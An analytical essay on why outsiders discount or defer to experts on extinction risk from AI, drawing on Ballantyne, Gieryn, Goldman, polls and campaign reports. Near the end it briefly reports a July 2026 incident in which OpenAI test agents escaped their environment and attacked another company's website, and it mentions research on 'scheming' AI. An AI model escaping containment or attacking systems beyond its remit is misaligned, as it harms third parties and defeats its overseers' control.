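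It's hard to say who the experts on extinction risk from AI are, because the subject raises what Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a hybridized question, one that people can answer well only by combining evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could cause human extinction is at least as mixed a question. Carlsmith's first and third premises, about what AI systems will be able to do and whether they will have unintended goals, belong mostly to machine learning. Whether companies and governments will put such systems to use is a question for economists and political scientists. Philosophers and decision theorists have the most to say about whether a system with an unintended goal would seek power, and security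 specialists about whether it could get any. Turning all this into a probability takes a forecaster's skill.

A machine learning researcher may know a great deal about how training goes wrong but have no special knowledge of how quickly an army would notice. A security analyst is in the opposite position. AI safety researchers come closest to covering the whole question, but their field is young and draws mainly on machine learning and philosophy, so an economist could fairly ask what makes them experts on how companies behave.

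People often treat specialists' silence as reassurance. "If it were serious, I'd have heard" is a good argument only when somebody has the job of speaking up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous. If the danger were clearly one profession's responsibility, and that profession had a 90% chance of raising the alarm about a real danger and never raised false alarms, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 1%. If the danger is nobody's responsibility, and the chance of an alarm is only 10%, hearing nothing should lower it to about 9%. She can't tell from the silence which case she is in, and she is likely to make the larger adjustment because she is used to dangers that some profession is responsible for.

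It was easier in 2014 than it is now to argue that experts' silence about extinction from AI meant they weren't worried. Anyone who has heard of the 2023 extinction statement and still assumes that experts aren't worried has either missed what some of them said or decided that they aren't the relevant experts.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Even specialists who notice the gap may hesitate to address it. Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the doses and found that they didn't have the effects he claimed. Cases like this give academics a good reason to disapprove of colleagues who make claims outside their own field.

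Ballantyne thinks that an expert who realises she is trespassing usually has two respectable options. She can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. Or she can give up confident opinions about the mixed question and answer only the parts that belong to her own field, which Ballantyne calls retreating to her "disciplinary trenches". Experts often retreat by saying that if people in the other field are right about one thing, then another thing follows. Under this norm, she can still investigate the larger question, but retreating is much quicker than learning another field, which takes years.

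When many careful people keep to their own fields, each of them acts responsibly, but the risk of extinction gets little attention. An economist works out what happens to wages if AI improves quickly, and a lawyer works out who is liable if it causes an accident. Neither has said anything false or denied that extinction is possible, but someone who reads both may still think that wages and liability are the only issues AI raises.

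Ballantyne's norm also applies to the people giving the warnings. When Geoffrey Hinton talks about extinction, he relies on claims about politics, economics and security, in which he has no special training, and this gives an economist a fair reason to be less impressed. But she would be trespassing herself if she then said confidently that there is no danger. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more relaxed about trespassing than Ballantyne. They think outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they also require outsiders to have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. On either account, being unsure after looking into the subject is easier to defend than being certain without having done so.

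Professions also defend their territory. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) introduced the term "boundary-work" for how scientists describe science in ways that exclude rival activities. He finds that they do this when they want to gain authority over something another profession claims, keep authority and resources from rivals by calling them "pseudo" or "amateur", or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

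Gieryn's example of the second is phrenology, the practice of reading people's characters from the bumps on their heads. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh its champion, George Combe, failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Anatomists had professional reasons for keeping him out, since he wanted popular opinion to certify scientific truth, but they were also right about phrenology. Similarly, calling the extinction argument science fiction may help scientists protect their standing, but that doesn't mean the label is wrong.

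Gieryn's third case has a closer parallel in AI. In 1982, American officials worried that the Soviet military was exploiting American research. In response, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences distinguished basic university research from its applications, and traced nearly all of the leaks to the applications. Elsewhere in its report, the panel stressed how much basic research contributes to technology, because that was a reason to fund it. An AI researcher can draw a similar line by saying that she publishes methods and that companies are responsible for what they build with them. Gieryn doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied, and scientists can choose which side to emphasise. His cases show how boundary-work operates, but not how common it is in discussions of AI.

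Careers may give specialists another reason to avoid the subject. A young economist needs papers in economics journals to get a permanent post, and the economists who referee them could easily think a paper about extinction belongs elsewhere. Victorian biologists had a comparable problem when there were hardly any jobs in biology. Gieryn quotes Thomas Henry Huxley's complaint that skill in the subject would not reliably earn "bread and cheese". But this argument rests on how academic life works in general, and there is little direct evidence that speculative topics have harmed anyone's career in this area. Funding can also encourage specialists to take up the subject. Ballantyne suspects that deans and funding agencies encourage academics to trespass on other fields by paying for interdisciplinary research, and governments now commission reports on AI risk.

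### Do the people closest to AI doubt it most?

When people outside a field leave its dangers to those inside, it matters whether the insiders are the ones who see the dangers. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they know how messy the work was. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use what the producers tell them, and highest among people who are alienated from the whole enterprise. The trough is the dip in uncertainty between the first and last groups. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that those who know a technology best trust it most and that the ignorant fear it.

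The near side of the trough fits AI fairly well, since the AI experts least familiar with safety work tend to be the least worried. The pattern may not be limited to AI. The 2022 forecasting tournament also covered risks such as nuclear war, and experts on the dangers tended to be more pessimistic than superforecasters, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* In either case, people may have taken up the subject because they were already worried, rather than become worried by studying it.

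Evidence about the middle group is harder to find. If the trough pattern holds, managers who buy AI systems and investors who back them should be the most confident. But the closest group in the polls, technology workers in YouGov's survey, were about as concerned as other Americans, though they probably include people close to AI research as well as people in the middle.

The pattern doesn't hold on the far side, because doubting AI can mean doubting that it will work or doubting that anyone can control it. MacKenzie's missile critics doubted that the missiles would work as advertised. People who have that doubt about AI will usually be less afraid of extinction, since the argument depends on AI systems that outdo the best humans. Some of the people most alienated from the AI companies hold the Distraction Argument. They have little confidence in the industry and don't fear its superintelligence.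 A graph with a single line for certainty can't represent both these critics and the most worried insiders, who are very confident in what AI will be able to do but have little confidence in anyone's ability to control it.

Most members of the public are distant from AI research but not alienated from it. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, they were much less worried than the experts about an AI accident of ordinary size, which is the opposite of what the trough predicts for people on its far side.

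In other fields, the people closest to the work are not always the best at seeing its problems. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. She found it difficult to divide them into producers and users of models, and modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the flaws in their own models. If AI is similar, outsiders who leave judging the dangers entirely to the people who build the systems may be relying on the wrong insiders.

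### Economists

Economists are a useful test because they work outside AI research but study much of what AI might change. They aren't ignoring AI altogether, so specialisation doesn't easily explain why they would treat extinction risk as somebody else's subject.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared academic economists' forecasts with those of AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that forecasters in government and business typically expect over the medium term. So the economists' typical forecast was no more sceptical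 than that of AI company employees.

When the researchers also asked experts to assume "rapid" progress, in which AI systems surpass human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts predicted substantial economic effects. Ballantyne recommends this sort of conditional claim to experts who want to avoid trespassing, since it leaves others to judge whether the rapid scenario will happen. This also shows how experts can give AI their attention without extinction coming up. Someone who accepts the scenario has accepted a good part of Carlsmith's first premise, and can go straight on to growth rates and employment. But the researchers chose the questions and set out to study the economy, so we can't tell from the results what the economists think about extinction, or whether they would have raised it unprompted.

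Economists have recently become more worried about AI's effect on jobs, which is clearly their subject. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press article saying that they once dismissed this threat, and that most still see little evidence of disruption but are starting to take seriously that it could come soon and worry that policymakers aren't ready. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in July that hundreds of economists admitted they were flying blind on AI. This change within a few years shows that economists aren't closed to alarming claims about AI. They may respond more readily to claims framed in terms they already know how to study, though jobs also differ from extinction in that the evidence builds up gradually and economists can look at last month's figures.

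### Legislators and their staff

Legislators vote on every subject, so they can't specialise as economists do. They rely on staff, committees and people who ask to meet them, and they have reason to ignore a subject until someone brings it to them.

The most detailed evidence on how lawmakers react comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings that she and her colleagues at the group held with British parliamentarians of all parties between late 2024 and May 2025. She asked them to support a statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. She reports that one in three agreed, though people had warned the group that such strong wording would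 never attract support.

The campaign later grew. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 initial briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, the House of Lords 35%, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which recommends giving the group more money, reports that by about April 2026 the statement had 125 signatories and the campaign had led to two debates in the Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. Roughly three full-time advisers did the work in Britain.

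ControlAI says its staff often meet lawmakers who had never heard of the risk and who leave the meeting as supporters. We would expect this if the main obstacle was that nobody had raised the subject with them. Politicians who had already considered and rejected the argument would be unlikely to change their minds after one conversation.

These figures call for caution because they come from the campaign itself, and politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the argument than those who don't reply. If the signatories come from all four legislatures, they make up roughly 7% of about 1,700 members. A backbencher also risks very little by signing. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians and their staff are usually too polite to say "I think this is stupid", so she looks for actions such as signing or offering an introduction. The same politeness makes it impossible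 to tell whether those who didn't sign rejected the argument, disliked the proposed regulation or were too busy.

In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios suggests that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety announced before takeoff that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would dismiss that warning as a matter only for aviation experts.

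### Specialisation and confident rejection

If specialisation were the whole explanation, most people asked about extinction from AI would say they didn't know. In YouGov's survey, Americans in general were more likely than technology workers to have no opinion, as we would expect if outsiders were leaving the question to others. But most of them still gave an opinion. This doesn't prove that they had thought about the question, because a pollster's list of options makes it easy to express an opinion one didn't have a minute earlier.

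People who defer to specialists should also roughly share their beliefs. A layperson who adopted the median AI researcher's latest estimate, 10%, would be alarmed. Someone who is calm because "the experts are dealing with it" hasn't adopted their estimate, most likely because she has never heard it.

Specialisation does not explain the people who are sure that the extinction argument is nonsense. Steven Pinker is a psychologist and Marc Andreessen is an investor, and neither answered it by saying that it was outside his field. Ballantyne discusses two justifications that trespassers give for judging questions outside their field, and either would suit a confident sceptic. The first is that the other field has no real expertise, which is how Ballantyne defends ignoring astrologers. The second is that skills from one's own field carry over, as when a scientist assumes that training in critical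 thinking is enough for philosophy.

Ballantyne thinks both justifications apply less often than people suppose. Skills sometimes transfer. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when shooting at an underwater target at a new depth. But people are poor judges of whether their own skills have transferred, and even a skilled outsider may lack the evidence. As for the first justification, he observes that researchers are often too quick to dismiss work they don't contribute to. Many philosophers have told him that a famous problem in his own specialism was a complete waste of time.

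Boundary-work makes the first justification easier to use. Once a respected scientist has called the extinction argument science fiction, a listener can conclude that there is no expertise to defer to and that his own common sense is enough. But he still has to decide to believe that scientist over Hinton, and specialisation doesn't explain why he does.

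## How does an outsider decide which experts and companies to believe?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, but they disagree sharply about whether AI threatens humanity. An outsider can't check their work, so forming an opinion means deciding which of them to believe.

An outsider choosing between experts who disagree faces what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/2-experts problem. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them in choosing. Goldman thinks she can still have grounds for believing that one expert has better reasons than the other, even if she can't follow either expert's reasoning. He therefore thinks a layperson's reliance on experts needn't be blind, though Hardwig had described it that way. Similarly, a juror who didn't see the crime can still ask whether each witness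 was at the scene and has good eyesight.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, third parties' assessments of them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments

Some statements in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell whether they are true, and others are exoteric, meaning she can. In Carlsmith's argument, the dentist can judge fairly well whether companies have strong reasons to build powerful AI systems, but not whether training tends to give those systems unintended goals.

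An outsider might learn something from watching experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point and the other never answers back, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

To use this method, an outsider needs to see a real exchange. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published an essay by Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks the threat is real. A day later it published *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), by a technology critic who doubts it. Most readers see less of an exchange than this, but Soares wrote first and had no chance to reply to Marx.

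The public often hears an estimate of the risk without the argument behind it. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign against the AI industry, Jones (2026) complains that Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over the danger of extinction, gave little detail about how it would happen. Jones also objects that journalists repeated a 10% estimate from one of Coxon's colleagues without asking for evidence. These are fair complaints about the interviews. There are longer arguments, such as Carlsmith's, but someone who only saw Coxon on television would have no reason to suspect that.

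### Credentials and numbers

Credentials don't help an outsider choose between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Counting more experts doesn't help either, because some prominent ones oppose the alarm. *Existential risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites two from language research, the computer scientist Chris Manning and the linguist Emily Bender. AI safety also has few credentials of its own. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field has largely given up peer review because it is slow, and many researchers publish first on web forums.

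Counting experts gives an unclear answer too. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed the extinction statement, while Manning describes a "large, quiet majority" of AI researchers who don't share such views. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. Goldman thinks a novice may be justified in siding with nearly unanimous experts, but not with a modest majority.

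He also doubts that the number of experts on one side matters much when they take their views from one another. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dentist thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that Hinton is four times as likely to believe in the danger if it is real as he is if it isn't. Learning that he believes in it should raise her estimate to about 31%. A second expert who is just as reliable and reached the same view independently should raise it to 64%. But if the second expert copied Hinton, her estimate should stay at 31%, however many others copy him too.

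Goldman shows that even if a second expert follows Hinton only some of the time, his agreement adds no evidence if he is just as likely to follow Hinton when Hinton is wrong as when Hinton is right. His agreement adds evidence only if he might have noticed a mistake that Hinton missed.

How AI safety researchers come to agree matters to an outsider deciding whether to believe them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imagined student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*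 with a campus group, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same community's forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their study as evidence of a risk of "monoculture" and proposes that outsiders should be able to check the community's claims.

Money also connects these researchers. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, the renamed grantmaker where Carlsmith wrote his report, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Funders and researchers often share offices, friends and partners. The article quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI systems with the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language read too much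 into the animals' behavior.

A novice who knows all this should count a hundred AI safety researchers as far fewer than a hundred independent witnesses, but more than one. Shared funding and friendships make it easier for a mistake to spread, but they don't show that nobody would catch it, and Transformer's sources say that people in the field mostly handle conflicts of interest in good faith. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, also found that AI safety research covers a much wider range of risks than existential ones. Hinton and Bengio made their names in mainstream machine learning, a field that regarded the safety community as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to one professor Transformer interviewed.

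When a hundred AI ethics researchers call extinction a distraction, those aren't a hundred independent opinions either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that work on AI safety and work on AI ethics, which concentrates more on present harms, form two separate clusters. The study's measure of how far links stay within each cluster was 83.1%, and most collaboration between the clusters depended on a handful of people.

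### The case for distrusting the messengers

Goldman says a novice should put more trust in an expert who has no reason to mislead than in one who does. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the studies funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations.

AI companies have an interest in what the public believes about their products. But the drug studies would lead us to expect them to play down the danger, as tobacco companies did. The critics therefore also have to argue that frightening people about AI advertises it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine able to destroy humanity sounds like one that deserves a massive share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) made a similar case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, published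 in the business magazine Fortune, so the argument isn't confined to the left.

The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the website Hugging Face. The article objects to calling the programs "agents" that sent each other "messages", because such words make software sound like a mind and therefore more valuable. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptical audiences. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the investor Michael Burry said the proposal was self-serving. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling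 B.S.*, he thinks a slowdown would protect the leading American companies from Chinese and open-source competitors.

Critics often call this "criti-hype", a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. According to UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, Vinsel meant writing by critics who believe the hype about a technology, become alarmed, and inflate it further. Jones instead uses the word for companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to promote them. The two charges need different evidence, because a journalist can be guilty of the first without selling anything.

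Other critics focus on ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that people in these movements use the language of safety to avoid accountability while building systems that harm marginalised groups. Torres also thinks that effective altruists, who tend to fear advanced AI, and accelerationists, who want it as fast as possible, have nearly the same vision of the future. If so, an outsider who hears these two camps argue may mistake their disagreement for the whole debate.

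Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* replies that the label lumps together very different people and blames all of them for the worst of any of them. That seems right about individuals, but Gebru and Torres could still be right that certain beliefs attracted people to the field, which would be another reason not to treat its members' opinions as independent. Carlsmith's premises don't depend on transhumanism or longtermism, though, and someone who rejects every movement in the acronym may still want to know whether AI could kill people.

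### Replies to the hype argument

The sales argument applies better to company heads than to professors, to Hinton, who said he left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company, or to Coxon, who quit. Jones treats Coxon as part of the same publicity cycle, but Coxon has less reason to promote an employer he has left. The argument isn't straightforward even for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2023, The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters* asked why he held no equity in the company if he only wanted to get richer. None of this rules out bias, since people can want influence or admiration as well as money, but it makes a purely financial motive less convincing.

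Warnings can also be bad for business. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a poll in which 57% of respondents said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and suggests that executives who keep describing disasters are partly to blame. When Anthropic restricted access to a powerful cybersecurity model, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access. An outsider can't tell from the announcements whether both companies were marketing or both had something to be careful about.

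Evidence from inside the companies would be more useful, and the little there is doesn't fit the hype theory well. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another account in the article describes communications and legal staff searching research papers for anything unflattering. These are anonymous recollections from one company, but they match what the drug studies would lead us to expect. A company could still suppress specific bad news while its chief executive talks grandly about extinction.

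Warnings also invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid, and Anthropic has spent years pushing for safety rules. Critics answer that large companies can afford to follow rules that would ruin small ones. They may be right, but the hype theory becomes hard to test when it can explain anything. The Indian Express article claims that the companies want governments to stay out of the way, while Burry thinks they want a slowdown that holds back competitors. When Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of its safety work, Burry took even the delay as more publicity for the technology's power.

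Even if the critics are right about motives, that doesn't show that AI is safe. Dentists make money by telling patients they need crowns, but some patients do need them. If a company would warn about extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning isn't evidence either way, and a listener should be as worried as she was before she heard it. The warning would be evidence of safety only if companies were more likely to give it when the danger was imaginary, and the critics haven't shown that.

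People who dismiss the risk have interests too. Marc Andreessen invests in technology, and researchers who study present harms compete with AI safety researchers for attention and funding. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do if all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is often our situation. The dentist seems to be in that situation. She has good reason to give little weight to what AI companies say about their own products, whether alarming or reassuring, but she can't tell from evidence about bias whether to believe Hinton or LeCun.

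### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people can't check the prediction now, but anyone there that day will be able to. If an astronomer predicts several eclipses correctly, even people who don't understand her methods can see that she knows something. But nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, and a prediction that humanity will survive until 2100 can't be checked in time to help anyone who has to decide now.

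The next best option is to check the same people's predictions about smaller matters. In 2019, OpenAI said that an early language model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to release. The Straits Times notes that the company later released it and nothing happened. Jones adds Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's that a man would walk on Mars within ten. These cases are a good reason to doubt technology executives, but Gates and Musk erred by being too optimistic. Their errors suggest that AI may turn out weaker than promised, which would reduce the risk. They are little evidence that people who worry about AI tend to be wrong. OpenAI's excessive caution about GPT-2 is more relevant, though it concerned misuse and not extinction.

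Jones also lists loss of control among the fears that have never come true. That is hard to reconcile with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked another company's website. The Indian Express calls the test's guardrails ill-defined, so carelessness may explain much of the incident, which was also far less serious than extinction. Still, people who had warned that AI systems would pursue a score by means nobody intended were partly right. Superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction well below 1%, have the best-documented track records in this debate, but only on short-range questions.

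*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up on Goldman's problem, though it agrees with him that laypeople have little hope of settling experts' disputes themselves. The dentist might reasonably give up too, but being unable to decide whom to believe is a poor reason to feel safe. If she equally trusts one expert who puts the risk at 20% and another who puts it at zero, a sensible estimate for her is about 10%.

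### Distrust and worry in the same poll

Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies about as widely as they worry about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 3% had a lot of trust in those leaders and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none.

Most Americans who distrust the AI companies are concerned about the danger anyway. Among all Americans, 74% have little or no trust in the companies and 73% are concerned. Since these add up to 147%, at least 47% must be both distrustful and concerned, which is more than three in five of those who distrust the companies. Distrust may still explain why some of the remaining quarter are unconcerned.

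One explanation is that people distrust companies in two ways. The dentist may think that Altman is exaggerating to raise money, which is a reason to pay less attention to his warnings, or that he is reckless and would release something dangerous to beat a competitor, which is a reason to worry more. Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate these, but a pollster could by asking whether companies overstate or understate the dangers of their products. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This result fits the second kind of distrust better, although someone who worries only about fraud or jobs might also support such standards.

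Who gives the warning probably matters too. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of Americans were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. DW's headline about the 2023 statement mentioned only "top AI executives", the signatories readers were least likely to trust, though scientists had signed it too.

### Is the risk becoming a partisan belief?

People also choose experts whose views fit those of the groups they belong to. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about nuclear waste has almost no effect on what happens to the waste, but if it offends her friends, it can seriously harm her standing with them. She therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right, and she may favor evidence for their view without noticing.

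In an experiment published in 2011, Kahan and two colleagues showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and varied which side he took on climate change, nuclear waste or gun laws. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when he took the side that people with their values usually favour. If Goldman's novice only recognises experts who agree with her, checking credentials and counting experts will both confirm what her group already thinks.

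For this to happen with AI, beliefs about extinction have to become a sign of which side someone is on. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives, which is some evidence that this is starting. But the gap could have other causes, since liberals may trust large companies less, for example, or may be reacting to who is in government.

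The people who make political arguments don't divide neatly into left and right either. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, and Andreessen, a venture capitalist, both reject the warnings, and Tom's Guide reports that critics of the companies' proposed slowdown come from across the political spectrum. American liberals have become more worried even as prominent writers on the left tell them that the danger is a sales pitch, which suggests they aren't taking their opinion from those writers. Most of Trump's voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk.

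In other research, Kahan found that on issues such as climate change, liberals and conservatives who knew more science were further apart than those who knew less, apparently because they were better at finding reasons for their own side's view. If the best-informed liberals and conservatives come to disagree about AI more than the least informed do, that would be a much stronger sign than the size of the gap that people are defending their group.

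## Is it reasonable to discount an argument because its conclusion is strange?

An outsider who can't decide between Hinton and LeCun can fall back on a simpler rule, that most claims that sound ridiculous are false. Extinction by computer program sounds ridiculous. The dentist could hear Carlsmith's whole argument, find no mistake in it, and still say there must be one somewhere. There is a respectable defence of this reasoning, even though it looks bad, and the best-known version comes from someone who is himself worried about AI.

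### Why it can be wise to ignore a good argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading a lot of pseudohistory when he was young. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct, then the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Since at least some of these theories were false and all seemed practically proven, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He now sides with the professors of archaeology and doesn't listen to anyone else on the subject.

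Alexander thinks most people have a broader version of this habit and are right to have it. Almost any politician, swindler or smooth-talking lover could out-argue a person with little education, so she protects herself by never letting anyone talk her into a belief that sounds weird. He says taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He gives terrorists as an example of what happens without the habit. Many are well educated, and he speculates that a clever engineer who has never been hurt by a bad argument is easier to recruit.

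He admits that the habit protects false beliefs as well as true ones, because what sounds weird depends on the people around you. In some circles, "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. People who lack the habit are more likely to become Velikovskians or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

Alexander's rule worked well for ancient history because the professors agreed with each other. When the original version of his essay appeared in January 2013, someone who applied the rule to extinction from AI would have found few eminent computer scientists who were worried, and could have set the argument aside. Now there are eminent computer scientists on both sides, so anyone who wants to side with the professors has to choose between them, which brings back Goldman's problem.

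### What the same argument is worth to two listeners

Alexander justifies his policy by arguing that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion. In most real cases, true arguments are more convincing than false ones, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much finding an argument convincing should then count. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

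Suppose that 1 in 1,000 strange, world-changing claims is true. When a claim is true, its supporters can produce an argument that the listener can't fault 90% of the time. The dentist knows little about the subject, so she also fails to find the flaw in 30% of the arguments for false claims. The probability that a claim is true, given that she can't fault the argument for it, is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.999) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

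Out of 10,000 such claims, 10 are true and 9,990 are false. The dentist can find no flaw in the arguments for 9 of the true claims and 2,997 of the false ones. So only 9 of the 3,006 arguments in which she finds no flaw have a true conclusion.

Suppose a specialist hears the same 10,000 arguments. She knows where such arguments usually go wrong, so only 2% of the false ones convince her. She is therefore convinced by about 200 arguments for false claims and 9 for true ones, and her estimate should rise to 4.3%. She and the dentist began with the same prior (the probability before hearing the argument), heard the same arguments and made no errors, yet she should end up about 14 times as confident. She might think the dentist stubborn, and the dentist might think her gullible.

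If false arguments seemed sound to the dentist as often as true ones, her estimate would stay at 0.1%, as Alexander says it should. But Alexander describes himself as refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a crank is right, which the arithmetic doesn't justify, because 0.1% is more than zero.

Nobody knows these error rates. The dentist's is probably higher for the arguments she meets than for arguments in general, because an argument with an obvious flaw seldom reaches television. The specialist may underestimate hers. AI safety researchers often joined the field because the argument convinced them, so their failure to fault it is a poor test of their skill. If the specialist failed to spot the flaw in 15% of false arguments, her estimate should be only 0.6%.

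The dentist can at least roughly estimate her error rate by doing what Alexander did with the cranks. She could read Carlsmith's case for the fourth premise, that AI systems will seek power, and then Thorstad's case against it. If each seems unanswerable as she reads it, neither should change her view much.

### How people check what they hear

People seldom do calculations like these when someone tells them something surprising. Sperber, Clément and colleagues propose in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They compare this vigilance to how we walk through a crowd. We trust strangers not to barge into us, but we also watch where they are going, and we watch more closely when somebody lurches. Because we are vigilant in this way, we can trust people safely without trusting them blindly.

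Some of this vigilance concerns the speaker's honesty and competence, and some concerns what the speaker says. A listener can't compare a new claim with everything she believes, so Sperber and colleagues suggest that she compares it with the few beliefs that came to mind while she was working out what it meant. If the claim contradicts those beliefs and she doesn't trust the speaker, she rejects it, as she would if a drunk in the street told her there was a white elephant around the corner. If she trusts the speaker and isn't very sure of the old belief, she corrects the belief. If she is confident about both, she has to revise either her trust in the speaker or her belief, and Sperber and colleagues expect her to make the smallest change that restores consistency.

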